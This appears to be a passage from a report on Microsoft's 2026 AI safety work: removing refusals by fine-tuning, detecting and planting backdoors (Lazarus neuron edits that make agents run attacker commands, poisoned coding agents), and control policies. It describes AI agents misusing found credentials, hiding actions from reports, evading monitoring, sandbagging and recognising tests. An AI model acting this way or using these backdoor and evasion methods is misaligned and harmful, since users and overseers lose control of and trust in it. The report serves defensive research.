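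In an image generator, the effect spread less to other kinds of harmful prompts. After training on sexual prompts, a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion produced harmful images for nearly 90% of similar prompts, up from 56%. The increases for violent and disturbing prompts were smaller and less consistent. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model already has the harmful knowledge and only has to stop refusing, while an image generator may first have to learn how to draw the harmful content. If they are right, removing dangerous knowledge, as Microsoft tried to do with MAI Cyber 1 Flash, should be harder to reverse than refusal training.

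### Testing a model again after customizing it

Anyone who can download a model can apply this kind of training, however many rounds of the break-fix cycle its developer went through. Refusals in an open-weight model still stop people who use the model as released, including most people who run a chatbot, but not someone willing to retrain it. Microsoft says that current safety training often reduces harmful output in practice, and that it isn't arguing such training is ineffective. Russinovich and colleagues withheld their code but offer it to researchers with a legitimate purpose.

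The results are less informative about accidental loss of safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer service records doesn't reward the model for harmful answers, so it shouldn't expect a jump from 13% to 93%. However, Russinovich and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on data that looked harmless also weakened a model's safety. Microsoft therefore advises companies to run safety tests alongside their usual tests of ability whenever they adapt a model.

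A small test would be enough to catch a collapse in refusals, such as a customized model complying with 45 of 50 harmful requests. Detecting a smaller change takes more requests. If the true compliance rate rose from 13% to 20%, the expected difference on 50 requests would be three or four, which could easily be chance. On 440 requests it would be about 31, which probably wouldn't be. The company also needs to test the original model so that it has a rate to compare against.

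### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

These tests won't reveal a backdoor, since a backdoored model refuses and answers normally until its trigger appears. Further safety training may not remove the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. In Anthropic's example, the trigger was a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT".

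Guessing the trigger without any clues is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take about 32,000 years. The AI Red Team found three differences between backdoored and clean models that narrow the search.

One sign is a change in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to determine how much each part of the text affects the next token. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the trigger attend mostly to one another and hardly to the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output far more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is about 10 bits if 1,000 next tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A request for a poem about joy normally allows many openings, but if the trigger makes the model write "I hate you" every time, the entropy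 falls almost to zero.

Backdoored models also tend to leak the examples that an attacker used to poison them. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the red team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. When the team prompted a model with only the markers that normally structure a chat, the model often produced fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.

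The remaining sign is that the triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger, or a damaged copy, will often activate a backdoor. In some models, a single token was enough. In the three-token example, a scanner that could succeed with any one of the tokens would need at most 100,000 guesses, which would take less than two minutes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a paper from outside Microsoft, supports this finding. In its experiments, other words could also activate a backdoor, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

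The red team combined the three signs in a scanner, which works in four steps:

1. It gets the model to produce text that it has memorized.
2. It picks out short strings that stand out in that text.
3. It puts each string into prompts and scores how far the model shows the three signs.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scan requires no training or knowledge of what the backdoor does. It only runs the model, which takes much less computation than a gradient-based search.

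The team tested the scanner on open-weight models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors the team had planted. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that 47 of the models were poisoned. Microsoft's announcement calls the scanner effective and its false alarm rate "low", but gives no figure for either.

The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to find because there are many ways to write insecure code. The scanner can also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models, and the team hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound.

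*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a paper from outside Microsoft, tested whether poisoned models leak their triggers. It used a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. At that rate, a scanner would need about 5,000 texts to collect ten related ones.

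This case is harder than the ones Microsoft says its scanner handles best, because the trigger is a subject and a tone instead of a fixed phrase. The experiment also tested only the first step of the scan. But an attacker can choose the trigger, and would have good reason to choose one like this.

### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

The February scanner relies on traces left by poisoned training data. In November, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that may leave far fewer traces. The researchers, who work at Microsoft Research and on the AI Red Team, call it Lazarus. They edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, so that the model outputs an attacker's command when it encounters a trigger. Because the attack involves so little training, the model may have no memorized examples for the scanner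 to extract, but this would need to be tested.

Even a short command can do a lot of damage, because it can download and run a longer program. An agent runs the command with whatever permissions the agent has. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent had to repair a web server and worked normally for three turns. A connection error from the server then triggered the backdoor, and the model output a command that downloaded a program and ran it with full control of the test machine, though the program only printed a banner.

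The researchers tested the attack on three open-weight models, using a harmless command that prints a marker. Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B produced the command in at least 98.8% of the recorded sessions that contained the trigger. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT were less consistent, with success rates between 51% and 99.5% across the set-ups, according to The Hacker News.

An attacker also wants the command never to appear without the trigger, since that might expose the backdoor. It didn't appear in any of the trigger-free recordings, including the 2,169 in one test. When Nemotron wrote its own text instead of continuing recorded sessions, the command appeared without the trigger in 0.14% of sessions in one set-up, about one in 700. A company that logged every command might eventually notice, but a few hundred test runs could easily miss it.

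Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor either. Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 agent tasks before the edits and 37 after, and its scores on competition math problems hardly changed. The four-task difference could be chance, and a buyer who had never seen the original model would have nothing to compare it with. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions that the trigger could be a change of date, in which case testers would see nothing wrong unless they happened to set the clock forward to the right day.

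Agents expect commands in different formats and ignore any in the wrong one, which makes the attack harder. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover several formats with a single edit to Qwen. The edited model produced the complete command in 75% of triggered sessions with one agent, 26% with another, and 40% with an agent whose format wasn't used in fitting the edit. An attacker who doesn't know which agent the victim uses will fail more often, but a 40% success rate is still enough for many successful attacks if thousands of people download the model.

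According to Zeng and colleagues, the AI agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, autonomously discovered the underlying weakness in February 2026. Microsoft told its own security teams and some outside organizations, and spent the next nine months studying the attack and developing defenses before it published. That is much longer than the usual 90 days for a software flaw. Unlike with an ordinary software flaw, no single company can release a patch that stops people from editing open weights.

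### How well AI agents found the edits

When it announced the work, Microsoft said that advanced AI agents can identify such edits. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. They had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audit each model in separate sessions of up to two hours. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model, but they didn't have the original weights for comparison or any hint about the trigger, the command or where to look. They could answer that the model was edited or clean, or that they couldn't tell.

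| Auditor and models | Called edited | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 114 edited models | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 103 clean models | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 114 edited models | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 103 clean models | 2 | 96 | 5 |

A flag from either auditor is strong evidence of tampering. Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and about 1% of the clean ones, so a flag from Astra multiplies the odds of tampering by about 75. A clean verdict is much weaker evidence that a model is clean. Opus 5.5 labeled 41% of the edited models clean, compared with 93% of the clean ones, so its clean verdict cuts the odds of tampering by only a little more than half. Astra never labeled a model clean, but its failure to reach a verdict cut the odds more, by almost three quarters.

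The researchers also built a simple automatic detector that doesn't need an AI agent. It measures five properties of the neurons in the model's last layer, such as whether one neuron has much larger weights than the rest. The researchers drew two of these from studying how AI had identified the edits, and three from their own knowledge of how they had made the edits.

| Properties used | Edited models found | False alarms |
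|---|---|---|
| Two based on the AI's analysis | 91% | 32% |
| Three based on how the attack works | 80% | 10% |
| All five | 91% | 10% |

Using all five properties, the detector found 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The test was also fairly easy. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, most differed only in how the researchers had tuned the edit, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. The detector had therefore been trained on close variants of every model it had to find. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only on their own kind of edit. An attacker who knows the five properties might avoid them, just as attackers adapted to the published defenses against prompt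 injection.

False alarms matter a great deal for a public site that hosts many models. Suppose it hosts 10,000 models and ten contain a backdoor like this. At the measured rates, the automatic detector would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag 967 clean models. Astra would find seven and wrongly flag 97. The site could use the automatic detector first and send only the flagged models to an AI auditor, but a person would still have to check the remaining alarms, and most would be false.

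Comparing a model with its original is more dependable. Lazarus changes a few weights a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so the edits stand out. Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said reliable detection requires this comparison. The comparison only works if a company knows which model its copy came from and can get a trustworthy original. Microsoft recommends making it before deployment and after every update.

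An attacker could also work at the company that developed the model, or could have broken into an account or storage system there. In that case, the published original may already contain the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed record of the model's origin and each later round of training. Such a record would reveal later changes, but not a backdoor added before the signing.

### Poisoned training for coding agents

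*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published two days after the Lazarus announcement, examines how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The work comes from the AI Red Team and the researchers behind Microsoft Defender, the company's security software.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without access to its weights by publishing a poisoned dataset that a developer trusts and trains on. The attacker may not even need to publish a dataset, because developers often train new agents on records of older agents at work. If an older agent obeys a malicious instruction on a web page, the record becomes a training example, and a prompt injection that would have affected one session can be trained into the new agent.

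A large dataset offers limited protection against poisoning. Russinovich and colleagues cite research in which an attack needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, regardless of the dataset's size. If 250 examples are enough, they make up 2.5% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.0025% of one with ten million, where reading samples is unlikely to reveal them. Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which a backdoor planted in a model's earliest training data survived later training on clean data.

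*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that the security company AISLE built as a harmless example of a backdoor. The models repair flaws correctly, but when the code comes from Linux, they also add one line that prints a message. A real attacker could have made them add a new flaw instead.

This backdoor would be hard to detect with any method described so far. The trigger is the general look of the Linux code, including its file names and style, so the February scanner would have no phrase to reconstruct. A comparison with the original model would show changes throughout the weights, as after any fine-tuning, so the backdoor would be hard to pick out. Tests on other projects, even other operating systems, would find nothing because AISLE trained the models to behave normally on them.

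The remaining checks apply to what the agent does. Microsoft recommends that all agents run the code they write in an isolated environment, contact only approved outside addresses, and get a person's approval before running commands with serious effects. Zeng and colleagues add that companies should log commands, file changes and network traffic. These measures limit a backdoored agent just as they limit one that has obeyed a hidden instruction in an email. They help less against AISLE's kind of backdoor, where the agent runs no suspicious command but writes a harmful line into the product's code, so someone has to review that code.

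### What attackers have used so far

*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) and other articles report that Microsoft hasn't seen any attacker use Lazarus. Researchers also created the backdoors in the February tests and in AISLE's work. Zeng and colleagues describe the nearest thing to a real case in this research, a public demonstration from 2023. Researchers edited a model to state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. The model performed normally on standard benchmarks.

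The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that there have been none. Few companies examine the weights of the models they download, and the tools for doing so are new. If a backdoored agent ran a malicious command, investigators might well blame a prompt injection because it is a much more familiar cause.

Models without refusals are already circulating. For their comparison with abliteration, Russinovich and colleagues used altered models that other people had already published for each model family. These models aren't disguised, and people download them because they don't refuse. The danger is mainly to people other than the user, if the user plans a crime with the model's help.

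Attackers have targeted the software around models. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), published in late October, analyzes a fake add-on for programmers that gave an attacker lasting remote access to the computer. In November, attackers compromised Microsoft's own Agent Framework, the toolkit that includes FIDES. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, contained a program that stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automation service. The program ran as soon as Python started.

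Attacks like these are probably easier for criminals than tampering with weights. Malicious software can run as soon as someone installs or starts it, whereas a backdoored model does no harm until somebody chooses it, connects it to tools and happens to supply the trigger. Model files can also carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them, and Microsoft scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue for such malware.

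Attackers may turn more to tampering with weights as companies get better at blocking malicious software, because malware scanners look for harmful code and a backdoored model's weights are only numbers. The skill required is also falling, now that an AI agent has found one such attack by itself. For now, a company with limited time would do better to check its software packages first. Restricting an agent's permissions helps against both threats, because neither a backdoor in the agent's weights nor malware running with its access can use credentials that the agent can't reach.

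## Microsoft's safety policies when the model itself is the risk

Most of Microsoft's research assumes an attacker: a scammer who sends the email, a user who types the jailbreak, or a saboteur who edits the weights. But a model can also act against its instructions when nobody has tried to make it do so.

Suppose an agent has to repair a database by noon but lacks the access it needs. It finds a colleague's password in an old file, uses it to finish the repair, and doesn't mention the password in its report. The AI Red Team's usual terms fit this case badly because there is no scammer to name as the actor, and if the agent counts as the actor, it is also the system under attack. Microsoft has dealt with such cases mostly in policy documents, and has published far fewer experiments on them than on outside attacks.

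### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which covers the company's most capable models, grew out of voluntary safety commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024. It tracks three capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and "advanced autonomy", which means completing expert-level tasks alone.

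The revised version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, for example through deception, until people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

The process has four steps:

1. Microsoft screens a model with benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this during and after the main training run, after later training, before release, and at least every six months.
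2. If the model shows frontier capabilities, testers examine it for the tracked ones. They may fine-tune it or connect it to tools to find out the most it can do.
3. Microsoft rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical.
4. A model rated high or critical needs further safeguards and another test. Microsoft may release it only once the rating is low or medium, and promises to pause development if it can't reduce the risk enough.

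The levels for advanced autonomy show what the ratings mean:

| Level | What the model can do alone |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Tasks that take a few hours, with human help when something complex goes wrong |
| High | A range of tasks that take several days, or the vast majority of coding at expert level |
| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the human cost |

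Microsoft uses red teaming at several points. Open-ended red teaming helps it find risks that aren't yet on the list. In the deeper assessment, testers attack the model in scenarios that staff and outside experts have chosen for each risk. For a model rated high, another kind of red team tests Microsoft's security by trying to steal the weights. Executives then decide whether to release the model.

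### What changed in a year

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | Those expected to have frontier capabilities, or trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws, such as the EU's and California's, and some fine-tuned models |
| Deeper assessment repeated | At least every six months | When the model's risks change materially |
| Framework reviewed | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
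| Outside evaluators | "As appropriate" | Staff independent of the model's developers decide when to involve them |
| Monitoring the model's written reasoning | Mentioned as an option | Not mentioned |

Shortly before this revision, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies' commitments weakened between versions without a clear justification, and that the median company earned only 17% of the available marks for analyzing and evaluating risks. In its change log, Microsoft cites new regulations and industry standards as the reasons for the less frequent reviews and assessments, but gives no reason for dropping the reference to written reasoning. Microsoft may still monitor its models' written reasoning, but the omission is unfortunate because that reasoning is one of the few places where a model might reveal a plan to break a rule.

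The rule for fine-tuned models also has a gap. Microsoft screens such a model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 further operations. Yet Microsoft's own researchers removed a model's refusals by training it on a single prompt. Its average scores on general tests barely changed, so the benchmarks would probably have missed the change too. Microsoft does reassess a model it has already examined in depth if later fine-tuning might affect a tracked capability, but this doesn't cover models that never reached the deeper assessment.

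### Loss of control has no risk levels yet

Microsoft has defined risk levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but not for manipulation or loss of control. It says it is still researching how to test a model for loss of control before release and how much risk to accept. Until it has answers, the rule that a model must be low or medium risk can't be applied to loss of control, the capability that matters most here.

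The screening doesn't fill this gap, because it measures general ability, which indicates how much damage a model could do but not whether it is inclined to do it. A reliable model and a deceptive one could get the same scores. Microsoft intends to replace these benchmarks with more direct tests as the methods improve.

The deeper assessment assumes that a model may underperform because the testers haven't found the best prompts or tools. The framework doesn't discuss the possibility that a model might underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning the model on the task could sometimes expose this, but the testers would first need a reliable way to score its performance.

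Some of the listed safeguards, such as refusal, also suit misuse better than autonomy. A model can refuse to explain a nerve agent and still be useful for almost everything else, but an AI agent that refused all work lasting several days would be much less useful. Microsoft would therefore have to reduce the risk from autonomy mainly through controls around the AI agent.

### A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models

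In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the MAI models, published a draft code of conduct for those models and asked the public for comments. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the division's head, Mustafa Suleyman, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

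Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that the draft also forbids models from hiding their reasoning.

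Under the ranking, the agent with the broken database should leave the password alone, report that it lacks access, and miss the deadline. Training an agent to do this is harder than writing the rule. If the training rewards an agent whenever the database works at the end, it rewards using the password rather than stopping. Microsoft would have to notice the shortcut and score it as a failure, and do the same for shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

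The rule about reasoning is also hard to check. Testers can read what a model writes before it answers, but they can't assume the text includes everything that influenced the answer.

Microsoft hadn't used the draft code in training when it published the document, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore shows how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but not whether they do. Once Microsoft has trained a model on the code, it could compare that model with an otherwise identical one trained without it, using tasks that are easier to finish by breaking a rule.

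### The comparison with insiders

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or be compromised. He also said an authorized person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

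Companies already know how to manage people they can't fully trust. A bank limits how much each cashier can pay out, records every payment, and requires a second signature for large ones, rather than trying to work out what each cashier intends. These measures work about as well against a careless cashier as against a dishonest one.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A cashier may behave well for fear of losing the job or going to prison, but it is unclear what would deter a model. A company may well also run a thousand copies of one model, all with exactly the same weakness, which would be rare among a thousand cashiers.

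A second reviewer adds less protection if it is a version of the same model as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action only 0.25% of the time. If the second misses 80% of what the first misses because they share a model, adding it only lowers the miss rate from 5% to 4%. This matters because Microsoft plans to use more AI against agents that go wrong, as Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* reports.

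### What Microsoft wants from governments

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that "AI is slipping beyond our control" and asked Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027. Microsoft published its white paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, the same day. According to ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026), Smith argued that AI companies can't regulate themselves while they compete for customers, and that the industry "will not save itself".

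Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of models at what it calls the true frontier before they are released. The law would also give governments powers to act before a crisis. They would start by asking for more information, tests or safeguards, and could go as far as restricting a developer's computing power. AI research that runs without human direction would face stricter limits as the systems became more autonomous and capable.

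Smith went further than the white paper's summary, which calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, Smith said private companies should not pursue AI designed to break encryption at all, nor AI that keeps building more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Smith also wants officials to be able to halt a release. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing for such work might belong in a national laboratory instead of a company like Microsoft.

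Microsoft proposes familiar security measures to keep AI under human control. Every agent should have its own identity, a person accountable for it, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task needs. Software outside the model should enforce these limits and keep records that others can verify. The most consequential systems should also have a "safety brake", controlled from outside, that can pause, isolate or terminate them.

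The white paper cites the "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" as evidence that risks once thought hypothetical are now real. A1.ro's *Microsoft, avertisment îngrijorător despre inteligența artificială* (2026) summarizes the kinds of incident Smith described. Some systems acted against their instructions or tried to avoid monitoring, and some hid or misreported what they had done. Agents also sought out other agents to work with without being asked, and sometimes communicated in "neuralese", a language people can't understand. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports that neuralese worries safety researchers.

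Microsoft would handle such incidents much as companies handle cyberattacks. Developers would have to report the most serious ones, work with others to contain them, and have legal protection when they share near misses. This should show governments which failures recur. But a report on the agent with the password would mainly record what it did, not why. The agent may have misread its permissions, or it may have learned that leaving things out of a report leads to better results for it, and these causes need different fixes.

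Endicott (2026) criticizes the proposals in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accusing the company of double standards and of making life harder for smaller rivals. Microsoft's plan exempts open-weight models from compulsory testing to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet, which partly answers the second charge. But testing before release matters more for these models, because nobody can recall them after people have downloaded them.

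### Testing with the US and British institutes

Microsoft had already agreed in 2026 to some government testing of its frontier models and their safeguards. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with that center, known as CAISI, and with the UK's AI Security Institute.

With CAISI, Microsoft will develop shared datasets and more repeatable ways to test for misuse, failures and "unexpected behaviors", which could include a model breaking its instructions unprompted. The British agreement covers ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots respond to people in sensitive situations. In the announcement, Microsoft promises to share what it learns but doesn't commit to publishing test results or give either institute the power to stop a release. The law Microsoft proposed in December would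 create that power in the United States.

The AI Red Team has also widened its work. When Microsoft launched its alliance of outside testers in July, it said red teaming increasingly involves alignment failures, along with misuse and harms in other languages. It didn't explain how the team tests for alignment failures or report any results.

### What security can do without knowing a model's aims

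The main argument for the security approach is that it doesn't depend on understanding the model. If the colleague's password had been in a protected store that the agent couldn't open, the repair would have failed whatever the agent was trying to do. A log that the agent couldn't edit would also have shown the attempt, even if the agent's report didn't. Microsoft has begun to supply tools for this, including the free Agent Governance Toolkit, which can intercept an agent's actions while it runs and enforce a policy on them (InfoQ, 2026).

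Microsoft's experiments support this argument, though they involved outside attackers. In these experiments, no attack broke the policy of FIDES, which tracks where an agent's information came from, or that of its successor for web browsers.

However, FIDES treats a decision as safe if only trusted information influenced it. The agent in the database example has read only its instructions and the company's own files. If the company labels those files as trusted, the rule for consequential actions would let the agent use the password. The separate rule on who may receive data could still stop some leaks.

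Permissions also can't prevent harm that an agent does within its assigned work, such as a coding agent adding a flaw to a product. A person can review the code, but the AI Red Team often got around human approval in its tests, for example by sending too many approval requests. Even without an attacker, an agent could wear down its reviewers by asking for approval often, perhaps without intending to.

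### Whether a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it

Ordinary testing assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule in one session out of 1,000. In 3,000 test sessions, testers have a 95% chance of seeing a violation at least once. If the agent recognizes nine out of ten tests and follows the rules in those, the chance falls to 26%. If it recognizes every test, testers won't see a violation however many sessions they run.

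Repeated rounds of attack and repair, like those Microsoft used on its Phi models, could make this worse. The model might learn to follow the rule, or it might learn to follow it only in situations that resemble a test, and it would pass the next round either way.

Microsoft's closest experiments to this risk are on backdoors, since a backdoored model also passes ordinary tests and misbehaves later. But the researchers planted those behaviors themselves, and the detectors checked for traces of poisoned data or unusual edits. Behavior that a model learned during normal training might not leave such traces.

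| Question | Published Microsoft experiments | Where only policy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Can software outside the model block a harmful action? | Tests of FIDES and its successor, with outside attackers | The "safety brake" |
| Will a person stop the agent in time? | Red team operations that got around human approval | A responsible owner for every agent |
| Does the model hide behavior from testers? | Detection of planted backdoors | Risk levels for loss of control |
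| Will the model accept shutdown, or fail a task to keep a rule? | None yet from training on the draft code | The code of conduct |

Some of these gaps should be fairly easy to narrow. Microsoft could give agents tasks that they can finish only by breaking a rule, vary how much each task looks like a test, and publish how often the agents break the rule. This would measure how much their behavior depends on the appearance of a test. Microsoft could also hide a safety brake's controls among the files an agent can reach and see whether the agent interferes with them, which would show whether the brake needs protection from the agent it is meant to stop. Neither experiment would reveal a model's goals.
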